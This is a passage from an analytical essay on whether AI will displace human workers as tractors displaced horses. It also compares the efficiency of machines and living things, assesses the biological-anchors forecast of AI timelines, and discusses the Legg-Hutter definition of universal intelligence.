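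Demand for new horses also fell earlier and more sharply than the number of living animals, because a horse works for many years and farmers who had decided never to buy another kept using the ones they had. Olmstead and Rhode found that by the mid-1920s horses supplied only 15 to 30 percent of new pulling power, except in the worst years of the Depression. They also divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q". When it falls below one, buying a horse is cheaper than breeding one. The ratio dropped steeply up to the early 1920s and breeding dropped with it, so in 1925 breeding was a better guide to the horse's future than the census. The average age of the animals rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935.

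### Steady engines and sudden parity

Jones's argument still holds after the dates are corrected, because it is mainly about capability. Engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for a very long time, and horses were unaffected for most of it. Then, within a few decades, engines could do what horses did. By analogy, AI might improve steadily for years without threatening a particular kind of worker, and then overtake that worker quickly.

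The arithmetic supports this for any single job. An engine that improves 20 percent a decade goes from 10 percent worse than a horse to 10 percent better in about eleven years, because 1.1/0.9 is about 1.22. That is sudden after two centuries of gradual improvement. So the fact that a machine hasn't replaced anyone yet is weak evidence that it won't do so soon. People who dismiss AI because of what it couldn't do last year often miss this.

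Horses had many jobs, however, and some needed a better engine than others. Suppose that the hardest job needs an engine *R* times as good as the easiest one does, and that engines improve by a factor of *g* each decade. The time between the loss of the easiest job and the loss of the hardest is then

ln *R* / ln *g* decades.

If *R* is 3 and *g* is 1.2, this comes to about 60 years. A system whose relevant ability doubled every year would cover the same gap in about 19 months. All the jobs would be lost at nearly the same time only if progress were fast or the jobs were similarly difficult. But we don't know what *R* is for people, because nobody has a scale that ranks all human jobs by how good an AI system must be to do them.

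A single rate of improvement also describes the tractor's development poorly. Even with twice the horsepower, the giant tractors of 1910 could not have cultivated corn. Engineers had to make them smaller and more agile, and then find ways to attach and drive other equipment. Someone in 1910 with a perfect forecast of engine power would still have known very little about when engineers would make these changes.

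Above all, Jones's argument assumes that AI will become a general substitute for people. Locomotives improved throughout the second half of the nineteenth century, while English transport used more and more horses. Mary Hesse's condition for a good analogy is that the shared feature must be causally connected to the outcome. Engines clearly share steady improvement with AI, but horse numbers collapsed because tractors were general-purpose machines, and the original disagreement is about whether AI will be general enough to replace people.

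The comparison also leaves out workers' ability to improve. Selective breeding made farm horses heavier and stronger in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but only slowly. People, by contrast, can use each new machine, including AI, in their own work.

### Leontief's argument about jobs

The older argument from horses is about employment. Its best-known author is the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced. He extended the comparison in a 1983 chapter, which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints.

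He first explains why earlier machines had been good for workers. Engines took over the heavy labour, but somebody had to guide them, and more complicated machines required more thought. Employers competed for people who could do that thinking, and wages rose. DeLong similarly argues in *What would "peak human" look like?* that every source of power, from the horse and the watermill to the jet engine, needed something to control it, and that human brains were much better at this than anything else.

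Leontief's next premise is that computers replace mental work as engines replaced physical work. In a 1982 passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2016), he describes computers taking over simple office tasks and then increasingly complex ones. He argues that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. If so, whatever raised wages in the past may no longer do so.

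The usual reply, as DeLong sets it out, is that firms adopt a machine only if it cuts their costs. Prices then fall, and consumers spend the money they save on other things, which creates work for the people who lost their jobs. Leontief's third premise is that nothing guarantees this, and he uses horses as evidence. DeLong agrees, and points out that an economist could have given horses the same reassurance a century earlier and sounded just as sensible. The horse example is most useful here because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that displaced workers must always find other work, though it can't show that they won't find any.

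Finally, Leontief considers whether workers could keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. He says farmers could have kept horses longer by giving them fewer oats, but tractors would have kept improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food. Wages also have a minimum, and he thinks they could not fall far before reaching it.

Something close to this happened to horses. The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and hay also became cheaper, partly because horses were no longer eating as much of it. This kept horses competitive for a while, especially in the South. Only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already fallen by half since 1920 because tractors were displacing horses in the North. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to southern buyers.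 Cheap horses delayed the adoption of tractors, as we would expect from Leontief's premise, but southern farmers eventually bought tractors too.

Leontief also warned against taking comfort from productivity statistics. If a farm's harvest stays the same while its number of horses falls, the harvest per horse rises, and it is highest when only one horse is left.

The argument has been a poor forecast so far. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has generally been far lower since. Farm workers also fared much better than farm horses. In a working paper on mechanisation, Steckel and White put the number of people working on American farms at 13 million in 1910 and about 6 million a century later, while the national population more than tripled. The people who left, and their children, mostly found other work.

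The most likely explanation is that computers took over only some mental tasks, and people moved to the rest. The premise about mental work was not yet true, so what would follow from it has not really been tested. Leontief made one exception, for creative imagination, which he thought no machine could replace. That looks much less certain now that AI models write fiction and prove theorems.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

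Some economists think comparative advantage protects workers even from machines that are better at everything. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if doing it means giving up less of other work than it would for someone else. Even a worker who is worse than everyone else at every job has a comparative advantage in something, unless everyone's abilities are in exactly the same proportion. So there should always be some job worth leaving to people.

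This can be tried out on an imaginary farm. A ton-mile is one ton of goods carried one mile.

| | Ploughing in a day | Or hauling in a day | Hauling given up per acre ploughed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

The tractor is five times better than the horse at ploughing and ten times better at hauling. But in the time each takes to plough an acre, the horse could haul only 5 ton-miles and the tractor could haul 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

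Suppose a farmer has one horse and one tractor, must plough three acres a day, and can sell any hauling the tractor has time for. Without the horse, the tractor spends three-fifths of the day ploughing and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor needs only two-fifths of the day for the other two and hauls 30 ton-miles. The horse adds 10 ton-miles a day, twice what it could have hauled itself. So far the principle works, and the farmer should keep the horse if it costs nothing.

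But horses cost a lot to keep. If hauling sells for 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $2.00 a day. If its upkeep is $1.50 a day, the farmer keeps it. Now suppose that more farmers buy tractors and offer hauling, and the price drops to 10 cents. The horse then earns $1.00 a day, which is less than its upkeep, so the farmer gets rid of it. Nothing in the table has changed, so the horse has the same comparative advantage as before. The farmer can use comparative advantage to choose the horse's job, but not to work out whether that job covers its upkeep.

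Upkeep may also fall, as the price of hay did. But feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse, and cheaper hay did not reduce the time farmers spent on care. Each farm horse ate the crop from about three acres and also needed shelter. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, or roughly 63 hours per animal using Csorba's count of 12.6 million.

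For people, the equivalent of upkeep is the cost of living. A person could have a comparative advantage in some kind of work and still not earn enough for food and rent. AI might well make food cheaper, but it might also raise the price of things that are hard to produce more of, such as land.

### Are people better placed than horses?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that horses lost their jobs despite having a comparative advantage, but argues in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that people will do better, partly because AI is not a perfect substitute for them. Two inputs are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for people, an AI system that does the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers.

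Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily employers switch from one input to another when their relative prices change. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and a little under 2 for more and less educated workers. Tabarrok reasons that if two groups of people are such imperfect substitutes for each other, people and AI systems are unlikely to be perfect ones.

On the imaginary farm, if the tractor becomes twice as good at both ploughing and hauling, the horse still adds 10 ton-miles a day. If the tractor becomes twice as good at hauling only, each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10, so uneven progress doubles the horse's contribution. But if the price of hauling halves at the same time, the farmer gains nothing from the improvement, and if it falls further, the horse is worse off. Tabarrok concedes this and says that a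 rise in what people can produce alongside AI would not by itself guarantee higher wages.

Tabarrok's history is weaker. He says that horses and engines were close to perfect substitutes, with engines about equally superior at every task. But Olmstead and Rhode found that for the first decades tractors could plough but not cultivate, and that even in 1956 horses kept a much larger share of planting than of grain drilling. Imperfect substitution delayed the replacement of horses but did not prevent it, and the same could happen with people.

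He has a better point about technology. New machines like the tractor raised the farmer's output but not the horse's, because a horse can't drive one. The canal barge is an exception, since it made horses far more productive. But people can learn to use almost any tool, and they can move into jobs that didn't exist when they were born. An optimist has to believe that this adaptability will still help when the tool can also learn the new jobs.

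Tabarrok names some conditions that would defeat his argument. One is that AI stops getting much more intelligent while robots improve enormously. Machines would then take many human jobs without producing the scientific progress and extra income that might create new ones. Another is that AI produces something people can't make but everyone wants to spend most of their money on, perhaps status goods in a virtual world.

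In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that the central question in the dispute is what buyers do with the money AI saves them. When AI makes something cheaper, the buyer has money left over and spends it on something else. Labour demand collapses only if that something else also requires no human work, including for its parts, its delivery and the cleaning of the building where it was made. Albrecht thinks this is unlikely to happen everywhere at once.

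Albrecht's evidence is that spending has moved toward human work before. In 1929 American consumers spent most of their money on physical goods. They now spend about two-thirds of it on services, which pay out more of their value to workers. Industries that buy the most software pay 67 percent of their value added to employees, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. Albrecht also cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then services, with changing prices explaining the rest. If so, people moved to services mainly because they wanted more of them as they got richer.

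He then works out a lower limit. Suppose that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely, and that human labour makes up at least 30 percent of the cost of everything in the other 15 percent. The share of all spending that goes to workers is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent.

The multiplication is correct, but the limit depends on the numbers that go into it. If AI takes 95 percent of the economy, the same formula gives 1.5 percent, so Albrecht is wrong to call his result the lowest possible bound.

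He is right that a small share of a much larger economy could still be a lot of money. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of all income today. If their share falls to 4.5 percent, the economy must become about 13 times as large for their total pay to stay the same. That would take about 130 years at 2 percent annual growth, or 27 years at 10 percent. Whether workers end up better off depends heavily on how fast AI makes the economy grow, and on whether that growth comes before or after most of the jobs disappear.

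Defining collapse as zero human labour also makes the optimistic case too easy to make. By that standard, horse labour didn't collapse either, since farms still had about 3 million horses and mules in 1959. An 88 percent fall in human employment would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't count as a collapse under this definition.

In the long run, horses did have somewhere comparable to go, although Albrecht says they did not. According to Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, American horse numbers have been rising since the 1950s because people keep horses for riding, sport and company. Estimates for the years around 2000 range from about 5 million to 9 million, depending on who counted and how. Richer people wanted horses for their own sake, much as Albrecht expects them to want human carers and musicians. This recovery came decades too late to help the horses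 of 1930, and even the highest estimate is about a third of the 1920 total.

The economist Philip Trammell has given the best reasons to doubt that people will keep spending their money on human work, in an essay that Albrecht discusses. Trammell accepts that people may at first spend more on live music, handmade goods and personal care as they get richer. But he argues that AI will keep inventing new products that compete for the same money. Concerts also take up time that people could spend on better entertainment from AI. Other scarce things, such as beachfront land, compete with human work for the money that rich people spend on rarity. And as machines become cheaper to build, a growing share of income may go into investment instead of consumption.

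His example is the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20 percent as other drinks multiplied, even though plenty of people still liked it. The share of spending that goes to human work could fall in the same way, without anyone coming to dislike human work.

Albrecht replies that this would have to happen to every kind of human service at once. He also cites experiments in which people paid 44 percent more for human-made art, and 21 percent more for AI art, when others could not have the same work. That is some evidence of a lasting taste for human work. But the experiments measure what people will pay for one picture, while Trammell's argument is about the share of income they will spend on such things after decades of new alternatives. Trammell has the stronger argument. He expects the 15 percent in Albrecht's calculation to shrink,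 and past spending can't show that it won't, because past consumers had no such alternatives.

### Owning, designing and voting

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that compete with them. If the companies that make AI earn large enough profits, their owners can live well without working. But this protects only owners, and many people own very little. DeLong asks what would happen to people without property if their work came to be worth less than the cost of supporting them.

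People also decide which AI systems to build, whereas horses had no part in designing engines. People could put more effort into systems that make workers more useful than into systems that replace them. But each company chooses for its own reasons, and cheaper labour is usually one of them.

Leontief cared most about politics. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, because people can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter he imagined horses joining the Republicans or the Democrats. He joked that Congress could easily have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, perhaps by declaring them necessary for national defence and paying for them from the military budget. He seriously proposed shorter working hours and payments to top up wages. He opposed holding back the machines because he thought it would do more harm than unemployment, but voters could choose to hold them back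 too.

So people have much better defences than horses had, and they might use them well. But these defences don't make an AI system less able to do a job, unless voters or owners decide not to build it.

The horse's history is mostly evidence about what can happen after a general substitute exists, not about whether or when AI will become one. Someone in 1900 could have concluded from 150 years of canals and railways that horses always find new work, and someone in 1960 could have concluded from the tractor that machines always take over in the end. Both conclusions would have fitted the recent past, but neither would have taken into account what the next machine could do. To find that out in 1915, a farmer had to drive a tractor through a field of young corn and check how much of the crop survived.

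## Machines measured against living things

A 1915 tractor could outpull a team of horses but couldn't weed corn, so which was better depended on the job. The same problem arises whenever someone says a machine beats an animal, and it gets worse when they use the comparison to forecast AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, tried to measure the gap between machines and living things. He took problems that both engineering and evolution have solved, such as filtering blood and capturing sunlight, and compared how much energy or mass each solution needs for the same performance.

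| Device | Living counterpart | Measure | Result for the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | About 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | Up to 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Time to repay the energy it cost | About 10,000 times worse |
| Light sensor | Eye | Overall performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
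| Moving machinery | Muscles and limbs | Energy used | About 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | Brain | Calculations per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |

Christiano estimated that machines are typically 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) less efficient overall than their living counterparts, and that making them costs a further 2 to 4 orders of magnitude more. He was surprised that the gap was so small and so consistent.

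The solar panel does better than a leaf on one measure but far worse on the cost of making it. To compare the two, Christiano converted prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A panel cost about $1 per watt, which would buy 20 kilowatt-hours, so the panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun to generate that much energy. At five hours a day, this takes about 4,000 days, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. But the panel's price also covers wages and profits, while the figure for plants counts only energy. Christiano thought this method might favor evolution by as much as a factor of ten.

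Some of the other rows are rougher. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week, and Christiano guessed that kidneys use half a watt because they make up about 0.5 percent of the body's mass. But kidneys use roughly 7 to 10 percent of the body's resting energy, or 6 to 8 watts, which would reduce the gap from several hundred times to between 20 and 30. For moving machinery, Christiano gives examples but no full calculation. One compares a robot arm that weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5 with a human arm that weighs 4 and lifts 20. He also picked the devices by hand, and wanted a more representative sample. His estimate of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude is a reasonable first guess rather than an established rule.

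### Chips and brains

The computing row matters most for AI. Christiano compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip when he wrote. He put the chip at 50 teraflops, or 50 trillion arithmetic operations a second, for 300 watts, and the brain at 1,000 teraflops for 20 watts. By these figures, the brain does 50 teraflops per watt and the chip one-sixth of a teraflop, so the brain is 300 times as efficient.

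Christiano cut this to between 10 and 100. A V100 moves more data per operation than a simulated brain would probably need, and it calculates more precisely than neurons seem to. He also considered 1,000 teraflops an aggressive figure for the brain, and thought 100 teraflops was possible.

Chips have improved a great deal since then. Nvidia rates its B200, which went into data centres from late 2024, at about 2,250 teraflops at the same precision, using 1,000 watts. Real programs rarely reach a chip's rating, and Christiano's figure of 50 teraflops was 40 percent of the V100's rating. The table also uses 40 percent of the B200's rating.

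| | Teraflops | Watts | Teraflops per watt | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 50 | 300 | 0.17 | 300 times |
| B200 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 56 times |
| Brain | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | |

If we reduce the new figure by the same factor as Christiano reduced the old one, the brain is only 2 to 19 times as efficient.

The brain's 1,000 teraflops is the least certain number here. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the estimate in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal might be worth about one arithmetic operation, which makes 10^15 operations a second, or 1,000 teraflops. But Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy, concluded only that the figure probably lies between 10^13 and 10^17. At the bottom of that range, the B200 is already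 nearly twice as efficient as the brain, and at the top, the brain is more than 5,000 times as efficient.

The brain's advantage in manufacturing is much clearer. Growing a brain takes fat and protein containing about 2 kilowatt-hours of energy. Christiano priced the twenty V100s needed to match it at $60,000, which would buy 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. Even after he reduced the gap by a factor of ten to allow for likely errors, the brain's advantage was still a factor of tens of thousands.

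### The camera and the eye

Cameras and eyes are harder to compare because an eye does many things at once. In *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, Skorka and Joseph (2011) tested 24 image sensors against the eye on power use, field of view, sharpness, speed and several properties related to noise. They scored each sensor only on its weakest point, and by that measure the sensors were roughly 40 to 30,000 times worse than the eye (1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude). The weakest point was usually performance in dim light or in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas.

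Christiano used the same measurements but multiplied the gaps together. One sensor from 2003 used about ten times as much power as the eye, was ten times slower to register changes and was a hundred times less precise, which makes it at least 10,000 times worse. He then reduced this figure somewhat because the measurements favour the eye. The eye's measured sharpness, for instance, applies only to the centre of vision, and most of what we see is far blurrier.

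Most people who buy a camera would use neither method. They want to photograph a distant bird, and a camera with a long lens gives a far better view of it than the eye does and also records the picture. The camera is easily better by the measures people usually choose.

But an eye also heals when scratched, washes itself, runs on sugar from the blood and grows without a factory. A camera can do none of this, so someone has to wipe the lens, charge the battery and eventually buy a new camera. How much this matters depends on whether a replacement is available. A phone camera costs about $15 to make, so its owner hardly cares that it can't repair itself, whereas an animal in a forest relies on its eyes healing because it can't replace them.

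### Birds and aircraft

An airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, much faster than any bird can fly. It also carries more for its size. A harpy eagle can lift about three-quarters of its own weight, while the cargo version of the Boeing 747 can take off with fuel and freight that weigh nearly as much as the empty plane. But unlike the 747, which needs a runway and people to load it, the eagle can snatch prey from a steep slope, land on a branch and find its own food.

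Even when only energy efficiency is compared, whether machines or animals do better depends on the measure. AI Impacts planned to compare evolved and engineered solutions to about thirty problems, including swimming, jumping, sticking to surfaces and storing energy. It wanted to know how long engineers take to match evolution's best design, and what happens to progress around that point. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) gives its results for flight, using two measures. The first is the distance a flyer travels on a fixed amount of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, to credit heavy flyers for moving more weight.

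| Flyer | Distance per kilojoule | Kilograms × metres per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350 km | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 m | 2.2 |
| Model plane that crossed the Atlantic | 32 m | 0.12 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 13 cm | 0.042 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 2 mm | 0.61 |

On one kilojoule, less than the energy in a raisin, the butterfly travels 350 kilometres and the 747 travels 2 millimetres. But the 747 weighs about 300 tonnes and the butterfly about half a gram. Measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, the 747 is nearly three times as efficient as the butterfly, and the albatross is more efficient than both. Katja Grace of AI Impacts summed up the results as "Evolution mostly won" in *Flights of wonder* (2020).

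Two years later the result reversed when AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, a 75-kilogram drone that scored 111.7 on the second measure, about 50 times the albatross's score. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) calculates this score by dividing the 56,000 kilometres the Zephyr flew in 26 days by the energy in one full charge of its batteries.

The Zephyr runs entirely on solar power, recharging its batteries by day to fly at night, according to Airbus's *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*. Another 26 days in the air would have doubled its score without any change to the aircraft. AI Impacts left out solar energy for the same reason it left out the wind that albatrosses and butterflies ride on. That is consistent, but wind supplies only part of an albatross's energy, while the sun supplies all of the Zephyr's. If the Zephyr were instead assumed to use one full battery charge every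 night and the same amount of energy every day, its score would be about 2.1, almost the same as the albatross's.

People who doubt that AI will match humans soon often point to things the brain does that nobody knows how to build. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), uses aircraft to argue that this is weak evidence. In the 1890s, nobody understood how birds soar for hours without flapping or steer without crashing. A sceptic could have cited this as evidence that aeroplanes were far off, but it was poor evidence because engineers didn't need to copy everything a bird does.

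Kokotajlo adds that evolution would have made the brain complicated and efficient even if a simple design ten times the size worked just as well. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and not fit through the birth canal. A longer childhood would let an animal learn more but also leave it vulnerable to predators for longer. Engineers can often accept these drawbacks, so the brain's complexity is weak evidence of how complicated a machine has to be.

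Kokotajlo accepts a narrower version of the sceptic's argument, in which the sceptic has to show that the ability machines lack is necessary and that engineers won't find it soon. One candidate is learning from little data, since people need far fewer examples than neural networks do. He thought this could be made into a good argument but wasn't convinced by it. Language models have since become broadly useful while still training on far more text than anyone could read, which supports his doubt.

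Kokotajlo also collected data on engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He argues by analogy that human-level AI might arrive soon after neural networks match the brain in size and get a human lifetime's worth of training. This part of his argument is weaker, as he says himself. Samuel Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wright brothers flew, although its engine was several times as powerful for its weight as theirs. Kokotajlo could reply that good design explains why the Wrights flew first, while engine power explains why powered flight arrived in that decade. That may be right about flight, where physics explains why power and weight matter, but nobody has a comparable theory of how large a network must be to think as well as a person.

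### From kidneys to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra used comparisons like Christiano's in a well-known 2020 forecast, a draft report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a company could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To answer this, Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods, and then when someone could pay for them.

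Nobody knew how much training such a system would need, so Cotra used the brain as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives the median estimate for each of several ways to do this.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, in three versions | Enough to train a network that runs on about as much computation as a brain | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% together |
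| Genome | The same, but the network has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all of these estimates are far too low. The three neural network versions differ in how long the system must work before anyone can tell whether it is doing well, which might be anywhere from seconds to years.

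Cotra used the comparison between evolution and engineering to raise estimates of the computation a machine would need. Cotra supposed that a machine would need ten times as many operations a second as a brain to do the same work, or 10^16 instead of 10^15. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that does 10^15 operations a second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, for a total of 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this total to 10^28, partly because human-made devices are usually less efficient than natural ones.

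In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected computing to get cheaper, companies to spend more, and better algorithms to reduce the number of operations needed. From these assumptions, Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

The penalty is hard to defend. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that dialysis machines and solar panels have little to do with how good AI algorithms were in 2020. The same comparisons would produce nearly the same penalty for 2000 or 2040, despite completely different algorithms.

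Uneven progress makes this problem worse. Christiano himself estimated that chips had become about three orders of magnitude more efficient since 2000, while image sensors seem to have improved little between 2003 and 2008. If some gaps between machines and living things close quickly and others hardly change, a similar gap across many devices in one year may be a coincidence.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

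Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for decades, attacks the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He begins with an earlier forecast of this kind, made in 1988 by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain does about 10^13 operations a second, and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed roughly when he expected, but nobody had built human-level AI by then.

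Yudkowsky argues that a skilled builder could make a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations than the brain uses. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about a hundred sequential steps in the time it needs to recognise a face. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can take billions of steps in sequence. A computer that does 1,000 steps in sequence can imitate 1,000 steps done in parallel, but the reverse is often impossible, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. Precise hardware can also imitate noisy hardware more easily than the other way round.

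This is a good reason not to treat the brain's figure as a minimum, and current models give the argument some support. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it writes. If it writes 50 of them a second, it does roughly 10^13 operations a second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. But such a model can do much less than a brain, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't estimate how many operations a full replacement would need.

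Yudkowsky thinks nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly people learn to build AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but he says they know almost nothing about the other two.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method can set limits on the date without identifying the year. Training one huge model by brute force is a wasteful way to build AI, so if that becomes affordable by some date, a cleverer method may well succeed sooner. This is a fair defence of the method, but Cotra also used the result as a central estimate.

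### How the dates have fared

The 2052 date now looks much too late. In 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040, and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) Alexander says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Most of the report's other assumptions have held up well. Cotra expected AI to improve mainly because companies would train it with more computing power, and it did. Cotra was also close on how much they would spend. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) recalls that the report predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

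The big error was about how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on harder problems and assumed that each halving would take two to three years. According to the figures Alexander uses, algorithms became about three times as efficient every year, so the computation needed halved in less than eight months. When the analyst John Crox put updated figures into Davidson's later version of the model, the date moved to 2030.

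Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least research. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the warning at the time and complained that Cotra had spent the effort on the wrong things. Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late. He had also thought a new approach to AI might make the calculations irrelevant, but Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. Yudkowsky's own hints at a date may be too early. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

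The comparison with the brain had surprisingly little to do with the error. If the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of *G* each year, closing a gap of *N* orders of magnitude takes

*N* / log₁₀ *G* years.

Alexander puts the gap in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude. It would take 22 years to close at the growth rate Cotra's assumptions imply, about 3.6 times a year, and 12 years at the 10.7 times a year that Alexander reports. If training needed ten times as much computation, that would add less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster one. Errors in Cotra's comparisons with the kidney, the leaf and the eye would therefore not have moved the date much, but a mistake about how fast algorithms improve moved it by ten years.

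## What makes an ability narrow or general

Pocket calculators have been better than anyone at arithmetic for decades, but they are no closer to doing any other job. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage on bats and calculators in which Nick Bostrom says that the deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to replace people "across the board".

We could make a narrow machine more general by adding tasks until it did everything from tax returns to tennis coaching, or by giving it the ability to learn tasks nobody had built in. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort the many definitions of AGI. It also sorts them by the range of tasks they cover, which might be anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the things that matter to us. A machine can easily meet one definition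 and fail another.

### A score across all environments

The most ambitious definition covers every task that a computer could set. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat each task as an environment, which sends an agent observations and rewards and receives its actions in return. Chess is an environment, and so is guessing how a coin will land. The total reward in each is at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

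Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*,

summed over all environments that a computer can simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent should favor simple patterns, so agents that do should score higher.

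This example uses invented numbers and a world with only four environments. The specialist plays perfect chess and earns no reward in the other three environments. The generalist records which rewards followed its recent moves and repeats whatever worked.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which of two buttons pays | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
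| Press two buttons alternately | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guess the result of biased coins | 6 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Play chess | 20 | 0.00000095 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.00000095** | **0.086** |

The generalist scores about 90,000 times as much, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. They point out that Garry Kasparov, the champion it defeated, would still have been a formidable player if the rules of chess had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reworked it.

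But the weights have odd effects. If the generalist learned to play perfect chess, its total would rise by about a millionth. Improving from 0.50 to 0.51 at finding the right button would add 1,300 times as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

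A more serious problem is that *K* depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language alters *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but *K* is an exponent, so each additional bit halves the weight. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the game might take 2 bits to describe instead of 20. Its weight would then be a quarter, and the specialist would win with a score of 0.25. Hutter later accepted this criticism in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which calls the measure "entirely subjective".

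Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a test, and they don't know how well a human would score. The definition explains why being perfect at one complicated task doesn't make a machine general, but we can't use it to compare a person with a language model.

### Efficiency at learning

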